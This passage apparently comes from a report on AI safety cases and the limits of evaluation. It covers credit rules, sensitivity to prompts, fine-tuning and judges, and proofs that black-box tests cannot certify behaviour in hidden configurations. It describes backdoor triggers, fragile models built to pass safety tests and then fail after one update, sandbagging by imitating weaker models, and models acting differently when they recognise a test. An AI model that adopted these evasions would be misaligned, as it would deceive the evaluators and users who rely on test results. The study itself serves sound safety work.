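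The remaining criterion, minimax regret, has no counterpart among the rules for credit. An action's regret is the gap between its outcome and the best outcome available in the same circumstances, and a developer following minimax regret chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit of 60 units if the hidden configurations are safe and a loss of 50 if they are dangerous, while holding it back brings 0 either way. A developer following maximin would hold the model back, since 0 is better than a loss of 50. A developer following minimax regret would release it, since the largest regret is 50 from releasing and 60 from holding back. A developer maximising expected welfare would release it if they put the chance of danger below 60/110, or about 55%.

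Unlike these criteria, a fixed limit of 1% does not account for the benefits of release. A safety case that compares worst-case credit with such a limit may therefore be stricter than minimax regret, because it can rule out a product no matter how useful it is.

### How the wording of a claim fixes the rule

A developer often chooses a rule by how it words its top claim. One dangerous modification is enough to refute the claim that the model cannot cause harm however anyone modifies it, so the evidence has to cover the worst case. If the developer instead claims that nobody will modify the model, the claim is about access and people, and the set of configurations no longer includes modified ones. The table applies several wordings to the invented example.

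| Claim | Configurations that count | Rule implied | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model cannot cause harm however it is modified" | A, B, C and D | Worst-case | 20% |
| "The model cannot cause harm while its safeguards are on" | A, B and C | Mixed | 4% |
| "The model will not be modified" | A and B | Mixed, if the developer enforces it | 0.5% |
| "Harmful requests rarely succeed" | All four, weighted by use | Averaged | 0.23% |
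| "The model is safe, as our tests in the standard setting show" | A, standing in for the rest | Best-case | 0.1% |

The argument types that Clymer and colleagues describe can be read as fitting this scheme, although they don't use the vocabulary of credit. Their inability argument has to hold "in any realistic setting", including one where someone runs the model on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. This is worst-case credit over a set limited to realistic settings. Their control argument takes the developer's restrictions as given and assumes that some users and models will pursue their best available strategy for causing a catastrophe, which is close to the mixed rule.

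For a safety case as a whole, however, they require the probability of a catastrophe during the deployment to be below a threshold, such as 0.1%. Calculating this probability requires weighting each configuration by its likelihood. The same safety case can therefore use averaged credit in its top claim and worst-case credit in the supporting arguments. This is consistent because the maximum can safely replace an average that nobody can estimate. An average can't replace a maximum, since a low average does not support a claim about every configuration.

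Lee and colleagues sort claims by type and give sample wordings for each. Conditional claims were the most common type in the 112 studies they reviewed. A typical one is that a system is safe when authorised employees use it with text-only inputs from internal sources. They expect evidence that the developer enforces such a condition. An unenforced condition doesn't stop users from reaching the excluded configurations. For example, if a developer limited its claim to "customers who do not fine-tune" but kept selling fine-tuning, the 4% risk in configuration C would remain.

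Some conditional claims include a mechanism by which a system that is safe within tested limits detects when it has left them, then halts or hands over to a human. The developer can measure how reliably this detection works. Suppose a monitor in the invented example recognises and stops a share $q$ of the harmful requests in configuration D, and is equally good at spotting requests that would succeed and requests that would fail. The risk in D is then $(1-q) \times 20\%$, which meets the 1% limit only if $q$ is at least 95%. Configuration C needs a monitor that catches at least 75%.

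The word "cannot" is especially ambiguous. Lee and colleagues give examples where a system cannot reach the internet because the developer has cut off its access, and others where the limit is in the model itself, such as a trained habit of refusing. A reader could read any of these claims as an inability argument, but each depends on a restriction that someone may be able to remove.

Developers sometimes claim that a new model is at least as safe as an older one or a competitor's. Whether this is true can also depend on the rule used to combine the results. Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, recalculated published results from AgentDojo, a benchmark that measures how often attackers can hijack an AI agent through text that it reads during a task. Gemini 2.0 was safer than GPT-4o-mini on average, with attacks succeeding 20.8% and 27.2% of the time when the results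 were pooled as originally published. It was less safe in the worst case, with rates of 66.7% and 57.1% in each model's worst group of tasks.

The groups are sets of tasks rather than configurations, but the arithmetic is the same. Qin and Tong regard the worst-group reading as disputed and leave it out of their main analysis. They also found that Claude 3.5 had the lowest attack rate under all five readings they tried. If a developer's claim holds under every rule, the developer doesn't need to defend choosing a particular one.

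Readers can check this only if the developer publishes each configuration's results, because they cannot work out a maximum from an average. Qin and Tong's wider survey suggests that the necessary records are often missing. They tried to reconstruct past claims from 124 evaluations in Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests, but could not do so for 110 of them because evidence such as the original outputs or the judges' decisions was missing.

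## How much test results change with the configuration

The choice between best-case, worst-case and averaged credit matters little if a model behaves almost identically in every configuration, because all three then give nearly the same figure. Researchers have measured how much results vary by repeating a test while changing one thing, such as the wording of a question or the fine-tuning data. Several found differences of more than 20 percentage points.

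Some of these experiments changed the system under test, so the model behaved differently. Others changed only the judge, usually a second language model that marks the answers. A new judge can double a model's harmfulness score even though the model's answers are the same, so a safety case has to treat the two kinds of change differently.

### Early work on the wording of questions

In 2024 Mizrahi and colleagues compared 20 language models on 39 tasks, using about 6.5 million test items. For 25 of the tasks, they had an average of about 200 wordings of the instruction per task, which people had checked were valid paraphrases. Small edits had large and inconsistent effects. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" cut one model's performance by an average of 28% but raised that of a larger model from the same family by 46%.

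The wording also affected how the models ranked. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first with one wording and ninth with another. On 15 of the 25 tasks, switching between two of the wordings reversed the order of most pairs of models.

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, varied the user's whole request instead of a standard instruction. They wrote ten paraphrases of each request, checked them by hand, and gave all eleven versions to seven models. GPT-4 Turbo judged every answer, estimating how likely it was to beat GPT-4 Turbo's own answer to the same request. Llama-2-70B-chat's win rate was 29.18% on average, 9.38% counting only its worst answer to each request, and 54.86% counting only its best.

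The worst version of a request for one model did not reliably predict the worst version for another. The three Llama models all had the same worst version in only 2% of cases. The models also couldn't reliably identify which versions would produce worse answers. When Llama-2-70B-chat was shown its best and worst versions of a request and asked which would lead to a better answer, it chose correctly 58.92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So an evaluator who has found the most dangerous wording for one model can't assume it is the most dangerous for the next, and may have to search again after every update.

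These models are long out of date, so the figures are weak evidence of how sensitive a current model is. But the extremes depended on the number of wordings for arithmetic reasons, which apply to any model whose results vary.

### Why the extremes spread as evaluators try more configurations

Cao and colleagues also calculated what they would have found with fewer versions of each request. For every possible group of two versions they took the lower and the higher score, then averaged over all the groups, and they did the same for groups of every size up to eleven. For Llama-2-70B-chat this gives the following win rates, in per cent:

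| Versions tried | Mean | Lowest | Highest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.18 | 29.18 | 29.18 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 29.18 | 21.01 | 37.34 | 16.33 |
| 3 | 29.18 | 17.48 | 41.97 | 24.49 |
| 5 | 29.18 | 13.95 | 47.55 | 33.60 |
| 8 | 29.18 | 11.19 | 52.18 | 40.99 |
| 11 | 29.18 | 9.38 | 54.86 | 45.48 |

When an evaluator tries more wordings, the expected highest score rises and the expected lowest score falls, but the expected mean stays the same. Suppose three wordings score 10, 30 and 50. An evaluator who tries one at random expects a score of 30. The three possible pairs have highest scores of 30, 50 and 50 and lowest scores of 10, 10 and 30, so an evaluator who tries two at random expects a highest score of about 43 and a lowest of about 17. An evaluator who tries all three finds a highest score of 50 and a lowest of 10. The expected mean is 30 in each case because every wording is equally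 likely to be tried.

On a dangerous task, the "highest" column would be the worst case. An evaluator who tried only one version would report 29% for a model that reaches 55% with the best of eleven. An attacker who could recognise a good answer could get the higher rate by asking eleven times.

If two developers test equally dangerous models, one can report a more alarming worst case just because it searched more thoroughly. A worst-case figure therefore means little unless the developer also says how many configurations it tried and how it chose them. An average over a random sample does not systematically rise or fall as more configurations are tested.

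Cao and colleagues judged ten paraphrases enough because the scores levelled off. That may be enough to compare models, but the eleventh version still widened the gap by 1.3 points. The true maximum over everything a user might type could be much higher.

Testing many configurations can also overstate the worst case, because the highest score is partly luck. Mizrahi and colleagues tested each wording on only 100 questions. Suppose 200 wordings all had a true success rate of 50%, and the evaluator tested each one on a separate random set of 100 questions. Chance alone would give the scores a standard deviation of 5 points, and the highest of the 200 would be about 64% on average. An evaluator who reported 64% as the worst case would overstate it by 14 points. Chance doesn't explain all of the differences that Mizrahi and colleagues found, since these were statistically significant for 21 of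 the 25 tasks. Still, it is sensible to rerun the highest-scoring configuration on new questions before using its score.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Customers who fine-tune a model on ordinary business data can weaken its refusals without meaning to. To measure this effect, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on versions of two widely used question-and-answer datasets that contained no safety-related questions. They repeated each training run with five random seeds, which determine the random choices made during training, and saved a copy of the model after each of five passes through the data. Together with a follow-up experiment, this gave them 150 fine-tuned copies.

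They then gave each copy 440 unsafe requests and measured the share it fulfilled. Fine-tuning raised this share substantially for both models and both datasets, but the size of the increase depended partly on the random seed. After four passes through one dataset, Llama-3.2-1B fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, though the training was otherwise identical.

In the invented example of four configurations, "customer's fine-tuning" had a single risk of 4%. These results suggest that one number is too simple, even when every customer uses the same data and settings. A developer who tests one fine-tuned copy has evidence that fine-tuning weakens refusals, but only a rough idea of how much.

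The content of the data mattered more than the act of training. In the follow-up experiment, the researchers kept the questions but replaced the human answers with Llama-3.2-1B's own. Training on these did much less damage, and with one dataset the model was slightly safer after the first pass. To estimate the risk from its customers' fine-tuning, a provider would therefore need to know what they train on, not just how many use the service.

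Sampling temperature also affected the results. Fraser and colleagues generated answers at a temperature of 0, which makes the choice of words almost deterministic, and at 0.7, which makes it more random. The higher temperature raised the average score of the fine-tuned Llama models but had no clear effect on the Mistral ones. For Llama, the score ranges across seeds at the two temperatures overlapped so much that a team with only one fine-tuned copy could have concluded that the higher temperature lowered the score.

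Both models are far smaller than the frontier models that safety cases cover, so the percentages may not apply to them. The experiment also involved no attempt to do harm. Attackers who deliberately fine-tune a model on harmful examples can do more damage with less data.

### Gains from elicitation

Skilled users can get better performance from a model without retraining it, so evaluators try to do the same through elicitation. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists methods such as improving prompts, adding tools and scaffolds, generating several answers and choosing the best, and having several copies of the model criticise one another.

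The Institute cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have. The gain on any one dangerous task could fall well outside this general range. Even so, the range helps in judging the buffers in the safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues. One buffer allowed for further training with 10% of the original compute, and the other for a year of improvements in scaffolds and prompts. If the original tests used only simple prompts, the buffer for scaffolds and prompts would have to be much larger than the one for training.

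How far an evaluator should go depends on which attackers the safety case covers. The AI Security Institute points out that malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. A lone amateur may manage a few clever prompts, while a well-funded group could run many copies of a model in a custom scaffold, so the same model has a different worst case for each.

Company reports don't always let readers judge how much test results depend on the configuration. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for rarely explaining why their dangerous-capability results indicate safety, when the models often appear to perform strongly. If a developer also leaves out how hard it tried to elicit those capabilities, readers can't tell whether a skilled user would get slightly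 or far better results.

Test results can vary more as the system becomes more complex. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), says that each step from testing a model to testing a system and then a group of agents adds sources of variance. There are also more configurations to test. With three system prompts, three sets of tools and three scaffolds, an evaluator has 27 combinations to run.

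### When only the judge changes

In all the experiments so far, a change in the system produced different answers. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) kept the answers fixed and varied the judge's instructions. Six models each gave one answer to each of 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test. A single judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then marked every answer as harmful or not under twelve versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Half the versions told the judge to break an answer into separate claims, and the other half told it to assess the answer as a whole. The versions also differed in whether they gave the judge the role of an expert, which half did.

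| Model that wrote the answers | Lowest share marked harmful | Highest share marked harmful |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |

If a developer had set a limit of 10%, DeepSeek V3 would have failed and GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2 would have passed under every version of the judge's instructions. The results for the other three models would have depended on the wording.

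Most of the variation came from rewording instructions of the same kind. For DeepSeek V3, rewording alone moved the rate by as much as 20.1 points. The effect also differed by topic. The share marked harmful moved by 39.6 points for copyright requests, where it is often debatable whether an answer does harm, but by 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests and 3.5 for cybercrime. These smaller changes are somewhat reassuring for safety cases about catastrophic misuse, but the average rate for chemical and biological requests was only 5.5%, so a 4.3-point change is still large in proportion.

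Zhang also tried other judge models. One of them, GLM-5, marked 14.2% of answers harmful, compared with 7.9% for Sonnet, but the difference probably comes from the wording of the instructions rather than from GLM-5 being stricter. GLM-5 worked only with the four versions of the instructions that had produced the highest rates in the main experiment, and Sonnet's rate with those four averaged about 17%.

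None of this variation is a difference in risk to users, because the answers stayed the same. A little algebra separates the two. Let $h$ be the true share of harmful answers, $a$ the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and $b$ the share of harmless answers that it wrongly marks as harmful. The measured rate is

$$m = a\,h + b\,(1-h), \qquad\text{so}\qquad h = \frac{m-b}{a-b}.$$

Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If it flags 13.3% of all answers, about 9.8% are actually harmful. Another judge that also catches 90% but wrongly flags 32% of harmless answers would flag about 37.5% of the same answers. These error rates are invented. Zhang had no human labels to show which instructions gave the most accurate result. An evaluator can estimate the rates $a$ and $b$ by having experts label a sample of the answers.

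A safety case should therefore not report DeepSeek V3's 37.5% as the result for the model's most dangerous configuration. An attacker can choose the system prompt but can't influence the instructions an evaluator gave the judge. The developer should treat the range as measurement error and try to reduce it. The exception is a judge that runs inside the product as a classifier and blocks the answers it marks as harmful. Rewording that judge's instructions changes what users receive, so the wording is part of the configuration.

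### The difference between tests and real use

A test is itself a configuration, with invented data and sometimes signs that it is a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* compares tests with real use. Models that often tailor their behaviour to what they think a test is measuring respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This surprised OpenAI, because one would expect a model to behave better when it knows someone is checking. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests gave useful information about which model was safer, but their rates couldn't be taken as rates for the product.

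The error was in the safe direction in that study, but it might not be in others. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model rated how far the model recognised each situation as a test and behaved differently as a result. The judge rated 43% of the transcripts high, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the behaviour look better or worse, or by how much.

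The objection is fair, and it greatly affects the interval for unseen use. If an evaluator treats the 43% as missing answers, and the model misbehaved in 1% of the remaining transcripts, the rate that the audit would have found with an unsuspecting model could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 43.6%. This treatment is harsh, since a model that recognises a test may still behave much as usual. But an evaluator needs to measure how recognition affects behaviour to justify a narrower range.

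### Anthropic's advice on recording test configurations

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) gives advice on designing, running and reporting safety tests. The company concedes that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. Such a claim requires testing both models in the same configuration and scoring them with the same judge. In Zhang's experiment, the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed with the wording of the judge's instructions.

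Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the company's warning that scores can change with the format of a question (multiple-choice or open-ended) and even with the order of the options. It says Anthropic recommends documenting the test configuration so that others can reproduce the result, checking AI judges against human experts and reporting statistical uncertainty. Zhang also asks for the judge's model and exact instructions, and suggests that test designers could report the range of results across several wordings.

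Two of Anthropic's practices show why a record of the configuration matters. It runs some tests with the usual safeguards off to measure how the model behaves without them, and a reader who didn't know this would misjudge the product. Ryan reports that, after incidents in its own tests, Anthropic also temporarily stopped running many tests that give models internet access. That was a sensible precaution, but results from a model without internet access are weaker evidence of how the same model behaves when customers connect it to the web.

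The record should also include the length of each conversation. Anthropic wants tests in which a second model plays the user and responds to each answer, because people often get harmful information by escalating gradually. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that a model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. This applies the worst-case rule within a single conversation, so the failure rate grows with the number of turns, just as the extremes grow with the number of wordings. A model with an independent 2% chance of failing at each turn would fail $1 - 0.98^{5}$, or about 10%, of five-turn conversations and about 33% of twenty-turn ones.

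## What testing cannot show about a hidden configuration

Researchers found the differences in the previous section by running the model in both configurations and comparing the results, which evaluators can't do when one configuration is hidden. In 2026 several authors proved limits on what tests of other configurations can show about the hidden one. Most of the proofs describe two models that give the same answers in testing but different ones in use, then show that a tester who sees only the answers can't tell which model they are testing.

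### A trigger that is rare in tests and common in use

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, studies a model with a trigger that is rare in testing but common in use. In a black-box evaluation, the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs without looking inside the model. The problem can arise without anyone hiding anything, as in the preprint's example of a self-driving car tested on routes with hardly any snow and then sold to somebody who drives only in a snowy region.

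The argument uses four quantities:

- $\varepsilon$, the chance that a test input contains the trigger;
- $\delta$, the chance that a request in real use contains it, which is larger;
- $L$, the gap between the expected harm on trigger inputs and on other inputs, with harm measured from 0 to 1;
- $m$, the number of tests, which the evaluator draws at random.

Srivastava compares a safe model, which has no trigger, with an unsafe one that gives the same answers except on trigger inputs, where the difference is unmistakable. The risk of the two models in use differs by at least $\delta L$. The chance that all $m$ tests miss the trigger is $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. When they do miss it, the evaluator sees the same results from either model and has to report the same estimate of the risk. If that estimate is close to the truth for one model, it is far off for the other, and the two errors add up to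 at least $\delta L$. For at least one of the models, then, the expected error is at least half of $\delta L$ multiplied by the chance of missing the trigger. Srivastava's own proof goes through an intermediate yes-or-no decision, which loses another factor of two and gives

$$\text{expected error in the worse case} \;\ge\; \frac{\delta L}{4}\,(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

Suppose the trigger appears in one test input in 10,000 but in a fifth of real requests, and the model does maximum harm whenever it appears. With 1,000 tests, the bound is $\frac{0.2}{4} \times 0.9999^{1000}$, or about 0.045, so an evaluator checking a limit of 1% would have an expected error of at least 4.5 percentage points. Running 10,000 tests lowers the bound to about 0.018, and running 30,000 lowers it to about 0.0025.

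If the tests never reach the trigger, $\varepsilon$ is 0 and the bound stays at $\delta L/4$ however many tests the evaluator runs. Similarly, more tests of the visible configurations didn't narrow the interval for unseen use.

An evaluator may want only to find the trigger, not to estimate the risk. If the trigger appears in one test input in 1,000, finding it takes 1,000 tests on average. Srivastava states that a 95% chance of at least one hit "requires" 2,996 tests and a 99% chance 4,606, but the proof shows only that these numbers are enough. The exact minimums are 2,995 and 4,603.

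These counts are useful only if the evaluator has some idea of $\varepsilon$, and for a hidden trigger there may be no basis for guessing it. Even finding the trigger leaves the risk uncertain, because it doesn't show how often the trigger will occur in use. A tester who sees the car skid once in snow learns that snow is dangerous for it, but not how often its owners will drive in snow.

The preprint shows no sign of peer review, but the short argument above is enough to confirm the bound.

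### Testers who choose their questions

A red team can follow up on suspicious answers instead of drawing questions at random. To cover such testers, Srivastava randomly makes each possible input a trigger with probability $\varepsilon$. Following up then doesn't help, because each new question has the same chance of hitting a trigger whatever the earlier answers were. For the worst model in this family, the expected error is at least $\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon)$.

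This bound is far weaker: with the same numbers as before, it is about 0.00002, some 2,000 times smaller than 0.045. A trigger scattered at random is as rare for users as it is for testers, so missing it matters much less. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a skilled red team would miss a danger that users meet every day, since the team can deliberately test any condition it thinks of, such as snow.

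Srivastava constructs a trigger that skilled testers can't find but users meet constantly. It uses a trapdoor one-way function $f$, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Each input consists of a request $x$ and a code $\pi$, and the model misbehaves only if $f(\pi) = x$. Whoever runs the deployment holds the key and attaches a matching code to every request, so $\delta$ is 1. A tester who guesses at random succeeds with probability $2^{-n}$ per attempt, where $n$ is the length of the code in bits, and no tester with realistic computing power can do noticeably better.

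The result assumes that such functions exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved. It also assumes that the tester can't compute $f$. A tester who could compute it could activate the trigger by picking any code, computing the matching request and submitting both. Most importantly, the result assumes that somebody built the trigger into the model and controls what the model receives in use, for instance through a system prompt that outsiders never see. The theorem is therefore relevant to a dishonest provider or a saboteur, but not to a model that went wrong by accident.

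### Behaviour after an update

A provider may have tested a model only before a customer fine-tuned it. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) asked in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* whether any test of the original model's outputs can certify how the model will behave after fine-tuning. Their paper passed peer review for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

One paper starts from a set of forbidden input-output pairs, such as a request for a bomb recipe paired with a working recipe. A model is statically aligned if it never produces a forbidden pair. It is robust to some update data if it still never produces one after a single training step of any size on those data. The paper proves that static alignment does not imply robustness, and that no black-box test can certify robustness, even with unlimited queries.

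The proof relies on the fact that different weights can give the same outputs but respond differently to training. For example, a toy network might multiply its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$. The weights $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ both return the input unchanged, so no test of outputs can distinguish them. Each network is then trained for one step, at a step size of 0.01, on an example in which the input 1 should give the output 0. Under squared error, each weight falls by 0.01 times the other weight. In the first network, both weights fall to 0.99, and the output for an input of 1 falls from 1 to about 0.98. In the second, $w_2$ falls from 0.1 to 0, so the output also falls to 0.

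Bakman and colleagues do the same with matrices in place of the numbers 10 and 0.1. With at least two hidden units, they can choose the matrix so that a single training step makes the network give any chosen answer to a chosen question. The number of answers they can plant this way grows in proportion to the layer's width.

The formal proof covers a network whose last two layers are linear and are trained with squared error while all earlier layers stay frozen. According to the paper, the result should extend to other measures of error. The proof constructs the matrix for particular update data and a particular step size, so it shows that for any given update there is a model the update would ruin, but not that there is a single model every update would ruin.

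To see whether language models can behave like this, the researchers trained "fragile" versions of two small open models to pass safety tests but misbehave after one training step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions with answers. The table gives the share of safe responses to AdvBench, a collection of 500 harmful requests, as scored by another model.

| Data used for the single update | Llama-3.2-3B, original | Llama-3.2-3B, fragile | Mistral-7B, original | Mistral-7B, fragile |
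|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 97.5% | 95.4% | 85.2% | 94.8% |
| The same 32 Alpaca examples | 97.3% | 8.5% | 80.9% | 4.4% |
| Other Alpaca examples | 97.3% | 9.4% | 85.1% | 23.2% |
| Dolly, another set of instructions | 98.7% | 22.3% | 78.8% | 8.0% |
| GSM8K, school maths problems | 97.5% | 92.3% | 78.6% | 85.3% |

Before any update, the fragile Mistral looked safer than the original, so a company choosing between them on this test would have picked the wrong one. But the effect depended on the update. One step on maths problems did little damage to either fragile model. With a training step ten times smaller, the researchers couldn't produce a model that first passed the tests and then failed.

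The fragile language models, unlike the networks in the proof, did not give exactly the same outputs as the originals, so broad enough testing might have exposed them. The researchers reply that someone building such a model could train it to pass whatever benchmark evaluators use. That works only for tests the builder knows about, so evaluators have a reason to keep some tests private.

The theorem limits what tests before an update can show, but evaluators can also test afterwards. A provider that runs its own fine-tuning service could repeat its safety tests on every customer's copy before releasing it, but it can't do this for customers who download the weights and modify them themselves. A safety case that covers those copies has to give credit to models that nobody has tested, and the original model's clean record does not justify a low estimate of their risk.

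### Many environments and the claim that a model never fails

Some results are more encouraging for evaluators. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, another peer-reviewed ICML paper, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) set out when a finite number of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. They call a source of inputs an environment, and one customer's requests could be an example. The model stays fixed, so the scheme covers a new system prompt, which is part of the input, but not fine-tuning, which produces a different model.

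Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate the model's failure rate in each of $k$ environments to within a margin $a$. If the environments have nothing in common, the number of tests must grow in proportion to $k/a^2$, so the evaluator can do little better than test each environment separately. Finding only the highest failure rate takes no fewer tests, since any environment might be the worst. An evaluator who knows how much each environment is used can estimate the average failure rate with far fewer tests by sampling requests in those proportions. The number of tests then depends on $a$ but not on $k$.

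When environments share many inputs, one test can count towards several of them. Wu and colleagues draw all the tests from a common pool and weight each result by how much likelier that input is in a given environment than in the pool. If $V$ measures how badly the best single pool fits the environments, and $\eta$ is the acceptable chance of error, the number of tests they need is of the order

$$\frac{(1+V)\,\log(k/\eta)}{a^2}.$$

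In one of their constructions, each environment uses a different half of the same inputs, and $V$ is at most 1. Ignoring constant factors, covering 1,000 such environments together takes about 500 times fewer tests than covering them one by one. This could greatly reduce the number of tests needed for worst-case credit when a product has thousands of known system prompts. But the evaluator must know every environment in advance, so the method doesn't apply to environments that are truly hidden.

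The same paper also proves a negative result about claims that a model never fails, or fails on at most a few inputs. For example, a program might take a 40-bit input, which has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and either work on all of them or fail on one block of 2,001 consecutive inputs at a random position. An evaluator who runs 137 million tests has at most about a one-in-four chance of hitting the block. An evaluator who misses it can't tell whether the program has 0 failures or 2,001. Choosing later tests based on earlier results doesn't help, because every test before the first hit passes.

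The faulty program only has to check whether the input lies between two numbers, so an evaluator can't dismiss it as too contrived. It fails on about two in a billion inputs, and someone who ran it on random inputs would almost certainly never see a failure. An attacker who knew where the block of failing inputs was could make it fail every time. The 137 million passes are therefore excellent evidence for averaged credit, if harmful users are no better than chance at finding the block, but very weak evidence for a worst-case claim.

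Wu and colleagues prove this for small logic circuits and expect, but do not prove, something similar for neural networks. They also describe a case in which worst-case claims are easy to test. A parity function reports whether the number of ones among certain bits of its input is odd or even. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so if a program is known to compute some parity function but may have the wrong one, 20 random tests would miss the error only about once in a million times. An evaluator could support a worst-case claim about a language model in the same way if there were independent reasons to think its failures can't be confined to a small share of inputs. But some jailbreaks depend on very particular wordings, which suggests that failures can be that narrow.

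### A floor on what a model can distinguish

The inability argument depends on evidence that a model can't do something. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues that behavioural tests can't provide this evidence without a further assumption, because evaluators are limited in what they can notice. The October 2026 preprint gives no indication of peer review.

In Mahran's worked example, a judge looks at solutions to maths problems but reads only the final answer, a digit from 0 to 9. The reasoning in each solution is either valid or flawed, so there are twenty kinds of solution, but the judge can sort them into only ten groups. The judge shows each solution to a model and accepts any reply it can't distinguish from that solution.

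Suppose one model reads both the reasoning and the answer, and always replies with a valid solution that has the right digit. A second model reads only the digit and gives the same replies. Both pass, and the judge can't tell that the first can distinguish more. A third model misreads 8 as 3, so it replies the same way to both and fails on at least one of them. Passing therefore sets what Mahran calls a floor: it shows that a model can draw every distinction the judge draws, but not that these are the only ones it can draw.

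A better judge lets a model demonstrate more ability. If the judge also reads the reasoning, the first model can show that it reads the reasoning too. But if it keeps replying as before, it looks identical to the second model, which can't read the reasoning. No judge of outputs, however good, can detect a capable model that copies a weaker one perfectly. If the copying is imperfect, the outputs may reveal that the model differs from the weaker one, but not that it is deceitful.

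Mahran warns against treating poor results as a sign of sandbagging. If testing is thorough, a detector based on failures in the judge's test would flag every honest model that misses a distinction, but never a model that hides its extra ability by answering as the judge would expect from a model of the judge's own ability.

If a safety case relies only on a model's behaviour to argue that it lacks an ability, the evaluator has to assume that the model was trying when it was tested. This can be read as a kind of best-case credit, because testing can't reveal whether the model was trying, and the evaluator assumes the favourable answer.

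The theory has other limits. Most skills require telling inputs apart, but being able to do so doesn't guarantee any of them. A system that copies its input passes the judge's test without being able to do maths. For the same reason, evaluators learn little from the floor about a language model that can repeat its prompt word for word. The floor also holds only if the evaluator tests every relevant pair of inputs, which is rarely practical, and only if the model's replies don't vary at random. A model that confuses 3 with 8 and guesses between them has up to a one in four chance of passing on both, although testing each five times cuts that to less than one in a thousand. Finally, Mahran proves that a perfect imitation exists, but not that a real model could compute it or would have enough information about the judge to try.

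*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reaches a parallel conclusion about what a model tends to do. If a model can detect signs that it is being tested, a pass shows only that it belongs to a class of models that behave well under test, and models in that class may behave differently elsewhere. The preprint demonstrates this with a small Llama model fine-tuned to comply when its prompt makes the evaluation explicit and to behave differently when the same intent is only implied. Santos-Grueiro still considers behavioural tests useful for finding faults and for supporting claims about the conditions they cover.

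### Possible models and likely ones

The negative results show that a bad model could pass the tests, but they don't estimate how likely any real model is to be one that does. Srivastava notes that the bounds don't imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers. Bakman and colleagues do not claim that ordinary training commonly produces hair triggers. They think milder forms may occur naturally, such as a model that goes wrong after several harmless updates, but they don't say how often.

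There is also a positive reason to doubt that training normally produces hidden misbehaviour. A blog post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that models will drift away from alignment because alignment is such a specific condition, but it also raises an objection to this argument. Misalignment that developers don't notice is a specific condition too, since developers would correct a model that drifted into obvious misbehaviour. Anyone who expects models to drift towards hidden misalignment therefore needs to explain what pushes them there.

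However, the theorems show that passing tests does not by itself establish that a model is safe in untested configurations. To reach that conclusion, a developer needs another premise, such as a low probability that the model is one of the unsafe ones. Finding a basis for that probability is a problem for averaged credit. The developer can also look for evidence other than test answers.

### Access to the model's internals

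An evaluator who can look inside the model doesn't have to wait for the trigger to appear by chance. Srivastava considers a probe that flags requests on which the trigger seems to be active. Suppose the probe catches 90% of trigger requests, wrongly flags 5% of the others, and flags 22% of a sample of real requests. The correction for a fallible judge also applies here, and it puts the true share of trigger requests at $(0.22 - 0.05)/(0.90 - 0.05)$, or 20%. Black-box tests can't measure this share, however many are run, because it depends on what users send.

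This method is demanding because the evaluator needs a sample of real use, or something close to it, and has to know how accurate the probe is. That accuracy is hard to establish for a trigger that nobody has yet observed. The preprint's formula for the necessary sample size is also unreliable, because its correction for the probe's errors isn't valid in general. For example, if the probe is right 90% of the time whether or not the trigger is present, a tenth of requests contain the trigger, and all other requests are harmless, the correction would put the harm on trigger requests at 0.56 when the true figure is 1.

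Mahran points out that if a probe gives different readings for two inputs, the model must represent them differently. If the readings are the same, the model may still distinguish the inputs in a way the probe doesn't detect. So a probe can confirm, for example, that a model recognises tests, but a negative reading is weaker evidence that it doesn't.

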